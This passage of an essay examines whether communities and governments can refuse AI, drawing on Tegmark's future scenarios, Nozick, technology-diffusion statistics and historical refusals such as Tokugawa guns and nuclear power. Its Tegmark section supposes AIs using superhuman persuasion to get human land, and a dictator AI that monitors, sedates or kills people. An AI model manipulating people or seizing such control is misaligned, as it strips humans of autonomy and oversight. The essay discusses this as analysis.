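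The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, hopes that a law that both humans and AIs accept would let people live on income from their property. Mohseni answers that people would no longer be strong enough to enforce the law themselves. Their safety would then depend on the AI that enforced it, or on limits its designers had built into that AI.

### Tegmark's places for unenhanced people

Four of the twelve futures in Tegmark's book show how much depends on that enforcer. Each leaves some room for people without enhancements:

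| Scenario | What keeps the room open | What could close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | Many superintelligent AIs respect private property | The AIs stop respecting it, or people agree to sell |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI values human happiness and diversity | The AI's aims change, or residents drift to other sectors |
| Zookeeper | One AI finds people interesting enough to keep | The AI loses interest |
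| Reversion | The advanced machines no longer exist | People rebuild them, or a natural disaster kills everyone |

In the libertarian utopia, the Earth has three kinds of zone. Machine zones hold robot factories and computers. People, robots and hybrids live together in mixed zones. Human-only zones ban enhanced people and any machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Life there resembles life today, but with much less poverty and cures for most diseases. Residents understand little of what goes on elsewhere, but many are happy.

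These zones began when groups of landowners agreed to forbid the sale of property to non-humans. The AIs, which are far richer than humans, follow a single rule that protects the property of every intelligent being. In the mixed zones, where people may sell, land becomes extremely expensive, and many owners trade a small part of their land for a permanent income. The ban on sales therefore protects human-only zones from land prices that could ruin a settlement in an open market, but it also means that every owner could make a fortune if the ban were repealed.

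Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last. The AIs need nothing from people, so it isn't clear why they would respect human property. Kurzweil expects them to respect people for having created the first machines, but Tegmark warns against assuming that AIs would feel gratitude. The AIs could also get the land without force. They could use superhuman persuasion to encourage campaigns for lifting the ban, and even a firm opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child.

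In the benevolent dictator scenario, people have more security and less independence. A single AI divides the Earth into sectors, including religious ones with strict rules and a traditional one where people grow their own food without fear of famine. Anyone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. But everybody wears a device through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. The AI also limits family size, carries out every punishment and gives all children a basic education. It governs people in the traditional sector as thoroughly as everyone else, even if they farm without it.

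Tegmark's zookeeper AI keeps people for roughly the reasons people keep pandas. He remarks that today's zoos aim to make human visitors happy, not pandas, so the AI's captives could expect safety and food but not the best life available to them.

In Tegmark's Reversion scenario, people live in a style borrowed from the Amish, but nobody chooses that life as the Amish do. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who understands science. Robots then demolish the cities and destroy themselves. Tegmark thinks that without such a catastrophe, broad relinquishment of technology would need a global totalitarian state, because any group that cheated would gain enough wealth and power to take over. Like Vinge's argument, this concerns keeping a technology out of the whole world rather than out of a single community.

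### Nozick's communities and the right to leave

The sectors resemble an older framework, described by the philosopher Robert Nozick in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which people form whatever communities they like. In the thought experiment behind it, as Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, everyone can create a world by imagining it, and anyone in a world can leave to create another. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Because people want different things, there would be many stable worlds and no single utopia.

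In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. A minimal state protects people from force and lets them join or leave communities. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought it enormously unlikely that anyone could plan one ideal pattern for a whole society. Communities could be as strict as their members chose, so a group that forbade AI would not have to justify itself to outsiders.

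Bader objects that people can move between imagined worlds without losing anything, while someone who leaves a real community may lose a home, a marriage and every friend. A person may therefore stay in a place that seems far from the best. Staying shows a preference for the community only if nobody is forcing people to stay and they would lose nothing by leaving. A superintelligence could make leaving easier, since a rich town could easily house and teach newcomers. It could also make returning harder. In Tegmark's human-only zones, a young man who left and accepted a brain implant could not come home with it.

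Someone also has to protect the right to leave, and Nozick gives that job to the minimal state. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's objection that the state would need taxes, which might make it impossible for communities that produce little surplus to survive. The state would also have to decide how to secure exit, which could mean anything from answering calls for help to inspecting every village. Kukathas prefers to have no state at all. Among superintelligences, though, having no state would leave a village at the mercy of the strongest one nearby.

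Children born into a refusing group never chose it. Nozick wrote that someone must ensure they are "informed of the range of alternatives in the world", but left open how. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* argues against school laws, on the ground that communities have to trade and will therefore teach their children useful skills. If compulsion is needed, it proposes instead letting people who were badly educated as children sue their parents or leaders once they are adults.

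That argument becomes weaker if machines make most human skills worthless outside the settlement, because trade would then give parents little reason to teach them. Damages paid in adulthood would also come too late for any enhancement that worked only in childhood. The opposite danger is that a superhuman teacher, asked only to describe the alternatives, could persuade nearly every child to leave. Parents willing to let their children hear a fair account of the outside world could still reasonably object to such persuasion, but a rule that allowed the account and banned the persuasion would be difficult to write.

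### Living by permission

Suppose a settlement keeps its farms, its worship and most of its children, but only because a superintelligence allows it. One could argue that it has still kept its way of life. Its members pray, marry and work as their grandparents did, and their grandparents also depended on a government that could have crushed them. Communities that rely on legal exemptions today don't usually conclude that their religion is no longer genuine. If the superintelligence is reliable and seldom interferes, its permission may affect daily life no more than a friendly state's army does.

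The other answer, which is closer to Ned Ludd's complaint in Kurzweil's dialogue, is that governing themselves was part of that way of life, and they have lost it. Mohseni's model includes a version of this point. People who want only goods may take few resources to satisfy, but people who also want the power to correct the AI need one that cares enough to accept correction. Today's minorities can usually vote, go to court or move abroad if their protector turns on them, but people under a singleton might have none of these options.

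The answer therefore depends partly on what the community values. A group whose faith has long taught it to live quietly under foreign rulers could accept a machine guardian more easily than one founded on self-rule. It also depends on what happens when the community and the guardian disagree. If the elders can refuse the guardian's school lessons or its limit on family size without losing their land, they still hold some authority. If they can't, the guardian has preserved their customs but taken over decisions they used to make.

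## How far and how fast technologies spread, from the tractor to chatbots

Researchers have two centuries of records on how ships, telephones and seeds spread, and about four years of figures on chatbots, but nobody has yet watched a superintelligence spread through a society. If useful technologies nearly always reach everyone eventually, a community that plans to refuse AI is going against a strong pattern, but its plan seems much less strange if they often fail to reach some groups.

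### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

The best-known case is hybrid corn in Iowa. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, by the sociologists Ryan and Gross, reports that the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and that nearly every Iowa farmer was using it little more than ten years later. Ryan and Gross asked 259 farmers in two small communities when they had first planted it. According to the encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation*, 10% had planted it by 1933, 40% by 1936, and all but two farmers by 1941. On average, farmers planted the seed nine years after first hearing of it. They usually heard of it first from salesmen, but it was mostly neighbours who persuaded them to plant it.

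The share of farmers using the seed follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Copying explains this shape, because there are few users to learn from at the start and few people left to persuade at the end. In the simplest model, the share of adopters grows each year by *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*/*K*), where *p* is the share that has already adopted, *r* is the speed of copying and *K* is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. Growth is fastest when *p* is half of *K*.

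Everett Rogers, a sociologist who grew up on an Iowa farm, sorted people by when they adopt a new technology. He assumed that adoption dates form a bell curve and drew his dividing lines at the average date and at one and two standard deviations from it. He called the earliest 2.5% innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards.

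The trade magazine Farm Equipment recommends the scheme to dealers, who can sell a new machine faster by concentrating first on the three earliest groups. That is sensible advice for selling tractors, but the scheme is awkward for studying refusal because its percentages include only people who eventually adopt. A farmer who has rejected a machine for good looks the same, as long as he lives, as a laggard who hasn't bought one yet.

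Hybrid corn also gave traditional communities little reason to object, because a farmer could plant it and keep the same fields, family and church. Ryan and Gross considered its acceptance extremely rapid compared with that of many other practices scientists recommended.

### Reaching a country and reaching its people

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries first used a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag has shrunk for newer technologies. Spindles and steamships took a very long time to spread, and much longer outside the West (Comin, 2016), while mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other.

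A technology counts as having arrived in a country even if, like the telephone, it is present only as a handful of devices in the capital. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) therefore separated when a technology arrives from how intensively it is used. The curve of a technology's use over time has roughly the same shape in different countries, but it may start later or run lower in some. Suppose two countries have the same number of farms. If one gets tractors 20 years after the other but eventually has just as many, it has a longer lag and the same intensity. If both get tractors in the same year but one never has more than half as many as the other, their lags are equal and their intensities differ.

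*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* applies this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but their intensity of use fell further behind. Late arrival explains a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the gap that opened in the twentieth. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, adds newer technologies and finds that the average lag is 41 years and that developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

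The difference in intensity may not be permanent. *Average number of years to adopt selected technologies by year of invention*, which covers inventions up to 2025, reports that the gap widened for most of the period and is now narrowing. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge by about 4% a year. They also found that the S-curve no longer fits once the data include how much people use a technology. The share of households with a telephone can't exceed 100%, but the number of calls has no such limit.

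For the competition argument, how widely a country uses a technology matters more than when it first arrives, because a country gains little strength from its first tractor. But we can learn little about communities from either measure. Imagine a country of 100 villages with 1,000 people each, where 98% of the population uses mobile phones. The 2,000 people without phones could be scattered, 20 to a village, and most of them very old or very poor. They could also be the entire population of two villages whose elders forbid phones. The national figure is 98% in both cases, but only in the first has every community adopted phones, in the sense that every village has plenty of users.

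### Who is offline, and why

Most people who live without basic modern technologies probably never had the chance to refuse them. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) collects the figures for richer countries, which it calls the Global North, and poorer ones, the Global South:

| | Global North | Global South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without electricity | 1.9% | 11.1% |
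| Not using the internet | 9.9% | 34.3% |

A third of people in poorer countries are offline, compared with a tenth in richer ones. Differences in income and access to internet cables easily explain that gap, so religious or political conviction probably accounts for little of it.

These figures don't distinguish people who refuse a technology from people who can't get it. Microsoft labels its internet figure "access", but the underlying International Telecommunication Union data count people who use the internet. Someone who has a good signal but stays offline on principle therefore falls into the same group as someone whose village has no mast. Electricity surveys that ask only whether a home has power have the same problem, because a family that turned down a connection gives the same answer as a family still waiting for one.

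### How many people use AI

Microsoft also publishes the broadest comparison of AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, during each period. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar en el mundo* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026, which make up the last row:

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
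| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening gap, which is true in percentage points, but adoption has grown by almost the same proportion in both regions, 26% in the North and 24% in the South. The gap would widen at first and close later if the South were following the same S-curve a few years behind. It would also widen if adoption in the South were going to level off at a lower level.

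Internet access explains part of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who use the internet suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North used AI in early 2026, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and new internet users there took up AI at the South's current rate, its AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This calculation is rough because only the internet figures cover all ages.

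In rich countries, lack of access explains much less. Nine in ten people there use the internet, but fewer than three in ten used AI, so most of the non-users were already online. AI use also differs widely between similar neighbours. The Finnish technology site ETN, in *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* (2026), reports that 49.4% of working-age people use AI in Norway, compared with 30.6% in Finland. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in the world at 73.3%, while the United States, home of several of the leading AI companies, ranks 21st. The Finns and Americans who don't use AI presumably include people who object to it, but they also include people who have never thought of a use for it.

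These are modelled estimates, and the definition of a user is broad. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that anyone who visits any of 19 tracked AI tools even once counts as a user. Microsoft mainly observes Windows desktops and tablets and scales the result up to cover phones. It gives countries with too little data a regional average, so a country that hardly used AI could look like its neighbours. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) adds that the data only partly cover Apple devices, and that consolidated figures for China, Russia and Iran are missing. According to ETN, Microsoft's next report will include more AI services, which should raise China's figure in particular.

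Our World in Data points out that the count also leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs. An accountant who never opens a chatbot would count as a non-user, even if AI in her spreadsheet drafts her formulas. A community that forbids chatbots but buys ordinary office software could be using AI without having decided to.

Other sources measure use differently. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools in less than three years, a total that includes anyone who tried one once and stopped. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans have tried a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It also cites a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025, in which 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI. Daily use is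 much less common. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global workforce survey by the consultancy PwC, in which 14% of respondents used generative AI every day and 6% used AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person.

| Share | Who it covers | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | Americans | Ever having tried a language model |
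| 38% | Employees in Gallup's survey, late 2025 | A workplace that has integrated AI |
| 31.3% | Working-age Americans, early 2026 | At least one visit to a tracked tool, by Microsoft's estimate |
| 14% | Workers in PwC's survey | Use every day |

The employees in Gallup's survey may not have adopted AI themselves. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that when managers impose a tool on their staff, the managers are the ones adopting it. A person who objects to AI can therefore be counted as a user because changing jobs would be too hard.

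These counts don't show why people stay away. A non-user may have no connection, no interest, a bad memory of an early chatbot, an employer who bans it or a congregation with a rule against it. Opinion polls only hint at the reasons. The Indian Express mentions a YouGov survey in which more than a third of respondents worried that AI would end human life, and another poll in which even hopeful people overwhelmingly said they would not pay extra to have AI on their devices. But people often use products that worry them, and someone who won't pay for AI may still use it when it is free.

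Some people with every opportunity to use AI argue for refusing it. Watters (2026) did so in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a university series about AI in education. Adoption figures would look much the same whether many people or very few agreed with her.

### Is AI spreading like a normal technology?

The title of Watters's talk refers to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI would transform economies and societies over decades, as earlier technologies did. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they reject technological determinism. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

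Their argument depends on separating several stages. Invention produces a new AI method, innovation turns it into a product, and adoption and diffusion spread the product through society. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a company builds a better language model, somebody makes a legal research tool out of it, and somebody then has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Each stage can only move so fast, so a laboratory breakthrough may change little at law firms for years. Products have to become reliable as well as capable, and organisations that do dangerous work change their routines slowly.

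If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, communities that dislike it have time to decide what to allow. Elders could watch their neighbours use it for ten years before making a rule, and see which uses broke up families and which only helped with bookkeeping. They would still have to decide, and the pressure described earlier could still build up over several decades.

Events since April 2025 support part of the prediction. AI reached nearly every country almost at once, and Microsoft calls it the fastest-spreading technology in history. But trying a free website takes much less commitment than planting a field with unfamiliar seed. The world figure has since grown by only about one percentage point a quarter. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the spread of AI felt "surprisingly slow", according to The Indian Express. The newspaper also reported that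 80% of firms in a large survey saw no effect on their productivity or employment.

Amodei made a similar point that month in Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). He says AI's abilities are growing exponentially, but companies take time to adopt them because of regulation, inertia and practical friction. Even if progress stopped, he thinks existing systems could have a much greater economic impact than they have had. In September, the AI researcher Lambert wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that AI was still a "rounding error" in everyday life and that the revolution could take a century. In November, Vinsel described adoption as so normal it was boring.

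Software is the clear exception. AI agents proposed about 83,000 code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft, which owns the site. Programmers already work on computers, can test a change within minutes and can usually undo a mistake. A hospital can't test or reverse a new treatment so easily. The limits on how fast a technology spreads therefore differ greatly between kinds of work, and they would slow a community of farmers more than one that lived by writing software.

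Invention is also far ahead of everyday use. AI now solves mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for years, while most people use it, if at all, as a better search engine. The theory allows for this gap, because its stages can move at different speeds. But it assumes that people carry out the later stages. If an AI could design the product, negotiate with the law firm and train the staff, human habits would slow its spread much less. Narayanan and Kapoor leave this case out because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. The slow spread of chatbots is therefore good evidence about AI that people must put to use themselves, but weak evidence about a superintelligence that could act on its own.

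*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI will spread slowly in some fields but rejects the label "normal". Its author thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, however long that takes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that slow change is harmless or easy to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that the social effects of cars and social media came from complicated interactions between people and machines, and that AI companions have already surprised most observers.

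### Late, or permanently outside?

The early part of a curve gives little idea of where it will end. Microsoft's world figures rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% can pass through both points, and so can one with a ceiling of 50%:

| Middle of the year | If everyone eventually adopts | If only half ever adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
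| 2027 | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| 2030 | 37% | 33% |
| 2040 | 86% | 49% |

Neither column is a forecast, since a better product or a ban could change the speed at any time. In 2027 the two curves would differ by about a fifth of a percentage point, far too little for Microsoft's method to detect, so nobody could tell from the curve that year whether everyone would adopt AI or half the world never would.

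Even a nearly complete adoption curve doesn't show whether the few remaining non-adopters are late or will never adopt. If Ryan and Gross had done their survey in 1936, they would have found that 60% of the farmers had not adopted hybrid corn, but all except two of those farmers had adopted it by 1941. The two might have bought the seed the following spring or refused it for the rest of their lives. If they had retired and sold their land to users of hybrid corn, a later survey would have found that every farmer had adopted it, although neither had changed his mind.

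Births can lower the share of people who use a technology. Suppose that 0.1% of a country's people belong to a community that refuses the technology, that the community doubles every 20 years because its children stay, and that the country's population remains constant. After a century, the refusers would make up 3.2% of the population. Use of the technology would have peaked and then declined even if no user gave it up, which an ordinary S-curve doesn't allow for. To find out whether such people are late adopters or will never adopt, researchers would have to follow the same families for generations and see what the children do when they are free to choose.

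## Governments that refused or gave up a technology

Governments are easier to study than families because they pass laws and hold referendums, so their refusals usually have a clear start and sometimes a clear end. But a government refuses for everyone in the country, including people who wanted the technology.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's rejection of firearms, Dafoe's main example of competition overriding a country's wishes, is the most famous case. The popular account comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth-century civil wars, but according to Perrin, the country gave them up after 1637 for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews listed a strong aesthetic preference for swords among his explanations and noted that the guns disappeared without any official ban. Perrin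 took this as evidence that a society can return to an earlier technology.

Japanese historians have argued since the 1980s that guns never disappeared from Japan. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence. In 1687, villagers in the domain of Matsumoto owned more than 1,000 guns, while its samurai owned 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Farmers used guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. After a large rebellion in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back.

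Japan largely gave up shooting at people and improving its guns. Villages kept track of who had a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. The shogunate, the military government in Edo (now Tokyo), also controlled the gunsmiths' orders. In Sakai, a centre of the trade, output fell from nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to at most about 500 a year by 1700. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a newer firing mechanism, from 1643, but never adopted it widely.

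The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that Japan's shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation. This also kept weapons from the regional lords, the rivals the shoguns feared most, so the refusal was itself a move in a military competition. Alternatively, a country at peace may have had little use for better guns.

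Lee, Passivirta and Zentefis offer an economic explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies*. In their theory, deadly weapons deter attacks but also shorten lives, which makes saving and investing less worthwhile. Deterrence prevails and peace reinforces itself where returns on investment are high, but where they are low, people stop planning for the future and violence grows. They count Tokugawa Japan as an example of lasting peace and West Africa, where traded guns led to escalating violence, as an example of the opposite outcome.

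The refusal did Japan little harm for two centuries, because it never had to use its old guns against a foreign enemy. Perrin concluded that an economy can be prosperous without growing, but the historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how the case proved that. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with armed steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports, and Japan signed a treaty the following year. By then the shogunate was too weak to rearm while controlling the lords, so it had to let them arm themselves, and it fell in 1868.

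Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945, when the police collected nearly 400,000 rifles within months. A foreign army imposed this refusal, though many people attribute it to an ancient Japanese tradition.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

In the traditional story, two Ottoman sultans banned printing in 1485 and 1515, and the empire fell behind Europe as a result. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces this story to early modern Europe. Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that the available sources don't support a ban. Europeans wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print, and a ban fitted their belief that Ottoman society was inadequate.

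One early explanation was religious. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes a European account from the period claiming that the Turks thought their scriptures would stop being scriptures if they were printed. They also supposedly feared that public clocks would weaken the authority of the muezzins, who call Muslims to prayer. If that was true, the empire was adopting technology selectively, since it had taken up cannon eagerly.

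Jews and Christians in Istanbul printed religious books for about 200 years before Muslims did, according to *Early Muslim Printing*, a master's thesis, so printing was not forbidden there. The first Turkish-Muslim press opened in 1727 with the sultan's support. Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan's decree listed ten benefits of printing, yet printing in Turkish and Arabic did not begin in earnest until the nineteenth century.

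In *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, Titleman lists the usual explanations for the delay in adopting printing: sultans' decrees, opposition from scribes, a small market for printed texts and the difficulty of printing Arabic script. *Early Muslim Printing* adds the arrival of lithography, a method from the 1790s that prints from a drawing on stone and so can reproduce handwriting. It also reports that Muslims were not allowed to print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800. So there may well have been a religious restriction, even if there was no general ban.

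If few Muslim readers wanted printed books, the Ottoman Empire was mostly late to adopt printing rather than opposed to it. How much the delay harmed the empire is equally uncertain. Schwartz points out that many scholars still expect printing to revolutionise any society it enters, even when they have begun to doubt that the Ottomans banned it.

### Nuclear power in Austria, Italy and Germany

Austria built a complete nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and never switched it on. The House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes how small local groups began the public debate with marches, letters to newspapers and meetings. In 1977 the People's Party withdrew its support for the plant, and the youth organisation of the governing Social Democrats proposed a referendum. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes.

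Austria's parliament banned nuclear power the month after the referendum. In 1985 the nuclear plant's owners gave up hope of opening it and began to sell it off in parts. It had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1.02 billion, according to *after the referendum*, a history of the site. The vote had been almost even, but opposition later became a lasting consensus. According to *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria*, Austrians now see opposition to nuclear technology as part of their national identity. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 helped build this consensus, as did hydropower, which supplies most of Austria's electricity.

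Italy had four working nuclear reactors when a referendum in 1987 effectively ended its programme. Voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. Meanwhile, the country became one of Europe's largest importers of nuclear electricity from neighbouring countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that prepares for new reactors. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but it doesn't authorise construction.

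The Italian government cited rising demand for electricity, climate targets and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine as its reasons. Memory of Chernobyl also mattered. In a June 2026 survey, about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember the accident. A refusal based on a frightening event may weaken as the people who lived through it die.

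Germany agreed with its power companies in June 2001 to phase out nuclear power gradually, sped up the exit after Fukushima and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since called the exit a serious strategic mistake that helped make Germany's energy transition the most expensive in the world, according to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*. In March 2026 he said that he regretted the decision but that it was irreversible, according to a post reproduced in Instapundit's *Decline Is a Choice* (2026).

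Some experts think Germany could still reverse its nuclear phase-out. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that former plant managers wrote to the government to say a restart was technically feasible. In November, Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported another call from experts for a change of policy. A blogger quoted by Instapundit thinks the real obstacle is Chancellor Merz's coalition partners, who would bring down the government. Each year of dismantling also makes a return more expensive, so a refusal can become harder to reverse even after the head of government regrets it.

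None of the three countries refused electricity from nuclear plants altogether. Italians who voted against reactors in 1987 still used some electricity from French ones. Italy refused to have the plants on its own soil, with their risk of accidents and their waste.

### Genetically modified crops

European Union farmers grow only one genetically modified (GM) crop, an insect-resistant maize, and almost all of it is in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. But European farmers still feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya each year, most of it GM.

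Mexico made a similar distinction in 2025, when it wrote a ban on planting GM maize into its constitution but kept importing GM maize from the United States. A country gives up little by refusing to grow a crop it can buy elsewhere. Zambia's decision in 2002 was far more serious, because it refused GM maize sent as food aid while millions of its people were short of food. Kenya banned GM imports in 2012 and lifted the ban ten years later during a severe drought, though opponents then challenged the decision in court.

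Europe's GM rules depend on being able to identify modified plants. This is easy when a crop contains a gene from another species, because a laboratory can test for the inserted DNA. Newer methods can make small changes that might also have arisen naturally, and tests may not distinguish the two. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to exempt many such plants from most of the rules. Supporters also wanted European breeders to keep up with foreign ones.

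### Cloning and inherited gene editing

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with nearly the same genes as an existing person. In 2005, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration calling for a ban on human cloning. The United States has no federal ban, but some states have one. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys with a method similar to the one used for Dolly, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human baby.

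Governments have found human cloning easy to refuse. Many cloned animals die early, few people want a cloned child, and infertile couples have other ways to become parents. A country that allowed cloning would have to wait about 20 years for the children to become soldiers or engineers, and having children without cloning costs less.

Many countries forbid heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that its descendants inherit the change, even though it might remove a family's disease or, one day, improve abilities. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its criminal law. The US Congress has blocked the practice since 2015 through a clause in its yearly spending laws that stops the drug regulator from considering applications.

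The ban on heritable gene editing is harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear reactors. Editing an embryo takes little more than a fertility clinic and a small laboratory, and the child looks like any other. The public learned of the edited twins only after their birth. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, so some investors evidently expect the rules to change. Many clinics already let parents choose among unedited embryos, which gives them some of the same benefits and makes the ban easier to accept.

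### What makes a refusal last

Refusals ought to last longer when the technology gives rivals little advantage, when the refusing country can import its products, and when cheating is easy to detect. The cases roughly fit:

| Refusal | Advantage to rivals | Can the products be imported? | Easy to detect? | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New firearms, Japan | Very large once Perry came | Yes, but the shogunate restricted trade | Fairly | About two centuries |
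| Nuclear power, Austria | Small | Yes | Yes | 48 years so far |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Small | Yes | Yes | 39 years, until the 2026 law |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Small | Yes | Yes | Three years since the last closure |
| GM crops, EU | Moderate | Yes | Yes, except some small edits | About 25 years, now loosening |
| Human cloning | Almost none | A patient could travel | Not before birth | Nearly 30 years so far |
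| Heritable editing | Small so far | A patient could travel | No | Decades in some countries, with one known breach |

Ottoman printing is missing because it may not have been a refusal.

Rivalry mattered most in Japan, the only case in which a foreign power threatened force. Germany and Italy lost no military protection when they closed their reactors, because both belong to NATO. Japan's refusal lasted a very long time but ended within a year or two of a strong rival's arrival, so how long a refusal has lasted is a poor guide to how secure it is.

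A country that refuses a technology can import what the technology produces, which makes the refusal easier to sustain but leaves the country dependent on neighbours that did not refuse. Italy depended on foreign energy for decades, and its government then used that dependence as an argument for building nuclear reactors again.

Detecting violations helps when someone wants to cheat, as He Jiankui did, but it doesn't protect a ban from a majority that openly changes its mind. This happened in Italy, where parliament changed the law on nuclear reactors.

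These three conditions don't explain why Austria's refusal has grown firmer while Italy's has weakened, since the two countries have the same entries in the first three columns. The reason might be that Austria has more hydropower for its size, or that it has made the refusal part of its identity. Seven cases, three of them about the same technology, are too few to separate the causes.

These cases aren't a fair sample either. Suppose governments had tried to refuse a technology 100 times, and 80 of those attempts had collapsed within a few years. If historians recorded all 20 lasting refusals but only 10 of the failures, two-thirds of the recorded attempts would have lasted, compared with a fifth of all attempts. Storytellers can also exaggerate successes, as Perrin did with Japan. And governments mostly choose to refuse things they can manage without, so the long life of such a refusal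 is weak evidence that a country could keep refusing something it would be much worse off without.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is easier to meet than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a system would only have to match people. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United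 States would also seek similar bans abroad.

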